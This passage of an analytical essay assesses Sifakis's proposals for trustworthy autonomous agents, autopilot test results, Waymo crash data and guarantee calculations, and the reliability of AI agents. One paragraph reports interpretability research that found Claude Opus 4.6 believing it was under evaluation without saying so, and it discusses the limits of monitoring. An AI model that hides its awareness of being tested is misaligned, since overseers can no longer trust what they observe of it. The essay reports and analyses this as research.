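| Autoware | Transition 18.0% | Stuck 4/4 | Transition 61.2% | Transition 16.7% |
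| Carla | Transition 9.0% | Transition 17.5%, stuck 2/4 | Transition 47.5% | Stuck 2/4 |
| LGSVL | Transition 31.5% | Transition 10.5% | Transition 58.1% | Unsafe 4/4 |
| InterFuser | Transition 5.1%, irrational 1.7% | Transition 12.5%, irrational 3.8% | Transition 65.5% | Transition 6.7% |
| MILE | Transition 9.5% | Stuck 2/2 | Transition 60.3% | Transition 16.0%, irrational 7.3% |
| Transfuser | Transition 6.8%, irrational 4.2% | Stuck 2/2 | Transition 71.5% | Stuck 2/2 |
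| LMDrive | Transition 2.5%, irrational 4.9% | Stuck 2/2 | Unsafe 2/2 | Unsafe 2/2 |

The entries for LMDrive at intersections are doubtful because the study's text describes most of those failures as wrong turns. The percentages also don't measure how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic. Transfuser failed 71.5% of a set of tests chosen to be hard, so it would not necessarily fail at 71.5% of intersections.

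Five of the eight autopilots, Apollo and all four end-to-end ones, were irrational. LMDrive, for example, merged successfully ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the second car should have made no difference. The other three showed no irrationality in these tests, but that did not make them safe. LGSVL failed at traffic lights from every starting state.

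### Why the hardest test is not enough

Worst-case testing lets testers infer some results instead of running every test. If a rational autopilot passes the test at 28 and 10 metres, testers can skip 40 and 10 metres and every other easier combination. If the autopilot is also determinate, a successful run covers every state the car passed through on the way. Without these two properties, a test shows only what happened in that test, and testers could never try every case because distances and speeds vary continuously.

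None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL was determinate when braking. In one test at an intersection, the Carla autopilot started at 5.0 metres per second, accelerated through the crossing and stopped safely. The researchers then started it from a state it had passed through in that run, 2.7 metres further on and moving at 6.3 metres per second. This time it accelerated more gently and hit the approaching car.

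Determinacy requires that a car need the same distance to stop from a given speed whether it starts braking at that speed or has already slowed to it. Constant braking meets this requirement. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. It slows to 27.5 metres per second over the first 14.4 metres and stops over the remaining 75.6, the same distance it needs if it starts braking at 27.5. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 metres per second than when it had slowed to that speed from 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres.

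Li and colleagues blame the design of the autopilots, but part of the gap may arise because they describe a car's state in these braking tests only by its position and speed. A car that has slowed from 30 m/s to 27.5 m/s is already braking, while a car that starts at 27.5 m/s may first have to apply its brakes. At that speed, a delay of 0.95 seconds would use up 26 metres. If this delay contributes to the gap, testers could restore determinacy by including brake pressure in the state. They still could not assume, from position and speed alone, that a car that stopped safely once will do so again.

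Good perception would not have prevented the accidents in the 2024 set-up, because the simulator supplies the autopilot with a description of its surroundings as perceived. The accidents therefore suggest that decision-making is hard to trust.

### What open autopilots cannot show

Li and colleagues had no access to the software of commercial robotaxis, so they tested open autopilots, which are a poor substitute. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested a version of Autoware in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver and too often for any company to run a taxi service with it. Li and colleagues' tests show that some autopilots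 are irrational or indeterminate, so testers cannot assume that an autopilot is rational and determinate. The tests do not show how often commercial autopilots lack these properties.

A simulator also leaves out much of what goes wrong on a road. The 2025 tests assumed working brakes, clear road markings and other drivers who obey the rules. A commercial car could do better than the open autopilots in these tests and still fail when a sensor gets dirty.

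### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Driverless taxis have built up a good record on real streets. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison, and it comes from the safety research of Waymo, the robotaxi company. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, and adjusts for the type of vehicle, road and location. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with serious injuries and with airbag deployments than the human benchmarks. At intersections, where the open autopilots did worst, collisions with other vehicles that caused injuries were 96% less frequent, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

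Later and independent figures agree. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million of those miles for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), injury crashes were 81% less frequent than for human drivers, and police-reportable crashes were 68% less frequent. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a 92% reduction in bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

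Li and colleagues object that safe miles prove little if they contain few conflicts, because a car that drives badly can also complete them safely. This is a good argument against quoting mileage alone, but a much weaker one against a comparison with people who drive on similar streets in the same cities, since they drive easy miles too. Their 2024 paper makes the better objection that a lower average can hide situations where the autopilot fails and a person would have coped. Kusano and colleagues found no significant increase in any of 11 crash types, but a type as broad as "single vehicle" could still hide such a situation.

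The results cover Waymo's cars in a few American cities, and the company's human benchmarks exclude freeways. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Within those limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. However, Sifakis and his co-authors ask for a guarantee of reliability, and Li and colleagues put the required level at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

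### How many hours a guarantee would take

Suppose a car fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it drives for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it does so, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this much luck would have a probability of only 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour would take about 300 million failure-free hours, or 34,000 years of continuous driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need a little over eight years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours.

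At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles come to about 13.6 million hours, less than a twentieth of the hours needed. If a failure means any crash with a serious injury, whoever caused it, Waymo's figures imply about three failures over those miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. The rates are about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for Waymo and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for people. By this measure, Waymo's cars are about twenty times as safe as human drivers, but their failure rate is still about twenty times the target. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a driverless car should have to be safer than the average driver or nearly as reliable as an aircraft.

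Mileage data can show much sooner how the cars compare with human drivers. Waymo's cars had no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 54 expected at the human benchmark rate. The same formula, applied to miles, gives an upper bound of 0.011 such crashes per million miles, against 0.20 for human drivers, so Waymo's true rate is very probably at least 18 times lower than theirs.

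The calculation also assumes that the software and the driving conditions stay the same. Over eight years, a company would update its autopilot many times and send it to new cities. To keep counting the hours driven before an update, it would have to show that the update left the car at least as safe, which for a black box again requires testing.

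## The revised architecture and the AI agents of 2026

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (September 2026), Sifakis proposed building agents around a store of explicit knowledge as a way to rely less on testing. Engineers could then examine what an agent knew and which rules it applied when it made a decision. He presented this as a possible way to make up for weak safety guarantees and conceded that nobody has shown it works.

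### Three modules around a knowledge base

The new architecture has a perception module, a reactive module and a proactive module. All three use and update a knowledge base, which includes the agent's current picture of the World (everything outside the agent) and of the Self (its own hardware, software and knowledge). The five functions from 2018 fit into the new architecture as follows.

| Function in 2018 | Place in the 2026 architecture | Example in a car |
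|---|---|---|
| Perception | Perception module | Detects a red light and checks that an intersection is near |
| Reflection | Situation awareness, in the reactive module | Predicts how traffic may respond to each thing the car could do |
| Goal management and planning | Decision making, in the reactive module | Selects the goal of stopping before the line and plans the braking |
| Self-adaptation | Reactive module for changes in the World, proactive module for changes in the Self | Makes way for an ambulance; has a failing sensor repaired |

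The main change is that self-adaptation, once a single function, has been split up. Part of it is now a duty of self-maintenance, which includes learning. For example, a car should notice that its map is several years old and set itself the goal of updating it. Sifakis calls this the hardest kind of self-maintenance because the agent has to recognize gaps in its own knowledge, and he gives no general method for doing so.

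In the abstract of a talk with the same title, Sifakis still described the functions as independent. This claim is even harder to defend when every module relies on the same knowledge base, because one wrong entry in the map can cause errors in perception, prediction and planning at once.

### Goals, norms and a low battery

An invariant goal is a condition that the agent must always maintain, such as never colliding. A transient goal is a target that the agent can reach and then set aside, such as parking. The car behind the lorry had the invariant goal of never reaching Bad and the transient goal of eventually reaching Target. A car needs both kinds, because with only an invariant goal it could avoid most collisions by never moving.

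Norms are rules that permit, require or prohibit actions in a given situation. An agent can break a norm, unlike a concrete barrier, but it risks a penalty. A value system assigns costs and benefits to outcomes so that the agent can choose between its options.

Sifakis uses the example of a car whose battery falls below 15% to show how the proactive and reactive modules work together. The proactive module detects the low charge and generates what he calls a meta-goal, a set of goals that could restore it. It discards any goal that the car cannot achieve or that the norms prohibit, then chooses the most useful of the rest. The reactive module receives the chosen goal as a transient goal and plans the drive, while still avoiding collisions.

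Suppose the car can go another 40 kilometres and has four options:

- Returning to base is impossible, because the base is 60 kilometres away.
- Charging at station A is prohibited, because the only road there is closed to cars at this hour.
- Charging at station B takes 45 minutes and costs 12 euros.
- Swapping the battery takes 30 minutes and costs 25 euros.

If the value system prices a minute at 0.50 euros, station B costs 34.50 euros in total and the swap costs 40, so the car goes to B. At 1 euro a minute, B costs 57 euros and the swap costs 55, so the car chooses the swap. The car makes the choice, but its developers or passengers set the price of a minute.

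Sifakis is inconsistent about whether a norm rules out an option or only adds a penalty to it. In his driving example, running a red light is ruled out, but elsewhere he describes breaking a norm as a trade-off between gains and sanctions. Suppose going to station A would take 30 minutes and cost 12 euros, plus a 5-euro fine for using the closed road. With time valued at 0.50 euros a minute, the total is 32 euros, so a car that simply adds the fine to the total would break the norm. Engineers can check a strict prohibition much more easily than a penalty, which works only until some benefit outweighs it.

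The paper also includes the comparison by richness of goals. Unlike the five axes of 2018, it can rank agents whose goals differ, but it does not account for human help. A car that handles intersections with a remote operator's assistance would rank above a lane-keeping system that needs no human help, and Sifakis does not say how to combine the two comparisons.

### What an agent does and what it knows

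Engineers judge traditional systems by behavioral properties, which they can define from inputs and outputs alone. Safety, security and speed are examples. Sifakis argues that AI systems also need cognitive properties, which depend on what the agent knows and how it decides. If an agent asserts that the Earth is flat, the output is the same whether the agent is lying or ignorant. He defines agent x as dishonest if

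says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

In words, x says p while knowing that p is false. A record of the agent's statements is enough to check whether x said p, but checking whether x knew that p was false requires access to its knowledge base.

Sifakis similarly defines irresponsible action as doing something while knowing that one's norms prohibit it. An agent that does not know of the prohibition is not held responsible. This leaves a loophole, because if a developer omits the rule about red lights, the car can run every red light without acting irresponsibly. The car is still unsafe, but only the developer can be blamed.

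The line between the two kinds of property is less sharp than Sifakis suggests. He counts rationality as cognitive, yet Li and colleagues showed through tests alone that some autopilots were irrational. Behavior can therefore disprove some cognitive properties even if it cannot prove them.

Three years earlier, Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, had judged systems by behavior alone. His "replacement test" generalizes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. System S₁ can replace system S₂ at a task if, for every test case t,

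P(t, C[S₂](t)) ⇒ P(t, C[S₁](t))

Here C is the setting, such as a road network, and P is the criterion of success, such as arriving without a collision. To replace S₂, S₁ must succeed wherever S₂ does. Suppose that, of four cases, a human driver handles 1, 2 and 3, and an autopilot handles 2, 3 and 4. Their average success rates are equal, but the autopilot cannot replace the human because it fails case 1. Crash statistics are averages, so they cannot show that a robotaxi meets this demanding standard.

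In 2023 Sifakis dismissed talk of machines' beliefs, desires and intentions as technically irrelevant. He argued that no black-box test can detect them and that in software they amount to knowledge, a set of possible goals and a plan. The 2026 architecture uses the same reduction, which lets engineers inspect an agent's knowledge and goals if the agent stores them explicitly.

He also became stricter about what success at a task can justify. In 2026 he wrote that an AI system should not be allowed to drive just because it passes the human driving test, since examiners assume that a human understands the rules and other drivers' intentions. This is a good objection to relying on a short test, but it has less force against Waymo's record of more than 270 million driverless miles, which directly measures much of what a driving test is meant to predict.

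### How unreliable are AI agents?

Sifakis describes current AI agents as capable only of low-reliability services, such as reserving a restaurant table. He supports this with the example of language models that translate ordinary questions into database queries, which generally get fewer than 90% right. At 90%, he calculates, the chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The calculation assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. If it noticed half its failures and retried each of those once, its success rate per query would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945, and it would get all ten right 57% of the time. If it noticed every failure and retried each once, it would get all ten right 90% of the time.

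METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers and doubles about every 3.6 months. Suppose a 27-hour task has 300 necessary steps. An agent that got each step right 90% of the time and never corrected itself would finish about twice in 100 trillion attempts. To finish half the time, an agent must get about 99.8% of the steps right, counting those it corrects. The 35% figure is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do on such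 tasks.

An agent that finishes a task half the time is still far from reliable. If the risk of failure is constant over the length of a task, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success shrinks to 8.7 hours at 80% and to about 23 minutes at 99%. Ordinary work may also be harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

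Agents are also weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. So Sifakis greatly underestimates how much agents can do, but he is right that they are far less reliable than he requires for safety-critical work, which is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

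He also cites a prediction by the consultancy Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. This is weak evidence about reliability, because it is a forecast and two of the reasons given are rising costs and unclear business value.

### Planning while the world moves

Sifakis argues that AI agents can plan only in static environments. In a changing environment, the plan has to be a tree, like the plan for the car behind the lorry. Language models can reason through several alternatives, but they produce a single list of actions, which is enough for organizing a trip but not for driving.

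However, an agent can revise its first list. A coding agent can run a program, read the error message and write a new plan, responding to its environment without ever building a tree. This works well in software, where little mostly changes until the agent acts again and mistakes can often be undone, but badly when an action is irreversible. A car that has pulled out to overtake gains little from replanning once it detects an oncoming vehicle. Sifakis's claim is therefore too broad for agents in general, but it is reasonable for situations in which a wrong move cannot be undone.

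He makes a better case against relying on reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn the highest average reward. Suppose a car earns 2 points for overtaking and loses 10,000 for a collision. If one attempt in 10,000 ends in a collision, collisions lose the car an average of 1 point per attempt, less than the 2 it earns, so it learns to overtake. A planner with the invariant goal of never colliding would rule out overtaking. But its guarantee also depends on assumptions about what other drivers will do, because a planner that allowed for their every conceivable action would never let the car onto the road.

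### Can anyone see what a model knows?

For Sifakis, the deeper problem is that nobody can check the cognitive properties of current AI systems, because their knowledge and reasoning are inaccessible. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have obtained partial access. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A closer reconstruction means that the description carried more information about the activation.

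The researchers used this method to examine Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and they supported the findings with independent methods. The second half of Sifakis's formula requires this kind of evidence. Staying silent would not make Claude dishonest by that formula, because it is not asserting something false.

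The method has serious limits. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description can help the second model and still mislead a human reader. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe another tool for identifying the concepts a model represents, which also produced spurious results that they had to filter out. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. They are also becoming more necessary because newer models, Lindsey reports, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

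Current systems therefore provide some access to their internals, contrary to Sifakis's claim, but he is right that nobody can yet verify their cognitive properties. Finding a belief in a model's activations can show that it is present, but a failed search does not rule it out.

His own architecture still has this problem to some degree. It builds on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up information in an external knowledge base before answering. The model also retains knowledge from its training. It could therefore assert p when the knowledge base contains nothing about p, despite having learned in training that p is false. An inspector who checked only the knowledge base would conclude that the agent did not know p was false.

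### Robotaxis that block the road

Checking each agent is not enough either, because agents that are safe individually can fail as a group. Suppose four cars reach a crossing at the same moment, and each must give way to the car on its right. They do not collide, but none of them can move. Sifakis argues that formal proof cannot rule out such failures in large systems whose members come and go, because these systems are too complex.

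His real-world example is less convincing. He writes that robotaxis blocked an intersection for hours because each car's optimization algorithm contributed to a total traffic jam, and he cites a December 2025 article in The Atlantic. He also cites an Associated Press report from the same day, headlined "Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage", for robotaxis that block emergency vehicles. The Atlantic article concerns the same outage, which Sifakis does not mention.

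The remedy depends on the cause. If cars block each other by competing for the same route, they need better rules for sharing the road. In a blackout, traffic lights can go dark, and a car that cannot cope with a dark light will stop even if it is alone. A fleet with the same software may then stop all over the city at once. Its cars need to handle dark lights better, or at least pull over before they stop. The blackout is good evidence that a shared weakness can turn many cautious stops into a public problem, but weak evidence that route optimization caused the jam.

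The replacement test of 2023 can cover both kinds of failure. Sifakis extended it to groups of vehicles, for which one possible criterion of success is the absence of congestion. A city could apply the test by simulating a blackout and checking whether a hundred robotaxis keep traffic moving as well as a hundred human drivers would.

### Who decides whether a system is safe?

The journalist 吴 (2026) interviewed Sifakis for the Chinese news outlet The Paper in October 2026, when Sifakis was attending the launch of a robotaxi research project. In the interview, *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责*, Sifakis said it was unacceptable for the people who develop a system to decide whether it is safe. He wanted independent regulators and opposed evaluation bodies set up by AI companies. He had made the same complaint in 2018 about manufacturers that certified their own robot cars.

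He also granted that AI agents working together can find weaknesses in complex digital infrastructure, perhaps better than people working alone. This is hard to reconcile with his September description of agents that can book a table or summarize a document. He suspected companies of advertising the ability to find such weaknesses in order to pressure governments and the public, which he compared to blackmail.

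Sifakis's main concern was that developers should be liable for the harm their systems cause, and should not be able to plead that a system was too clever or unpredictable. He did not want to slow down AI development for the sake of safety. Holding developers liable fits his view that punishment means nothing to a machine. It also closes the loophole in his definition of responsibility, because a developer would be liable for a car that lacked the rule about red lights.

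But liability applies only after someone is harmed, and no company can fully compensate for a death. Sifakis's other rule, that nobody should use a system that is not safe enough, applies earlier. If "safe enough" means about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, no company can yet show that its driverless cars qualify. Enforcing the rule would take them off the road, which for robotaxis would be far more drastic than the slowdown he rejects.
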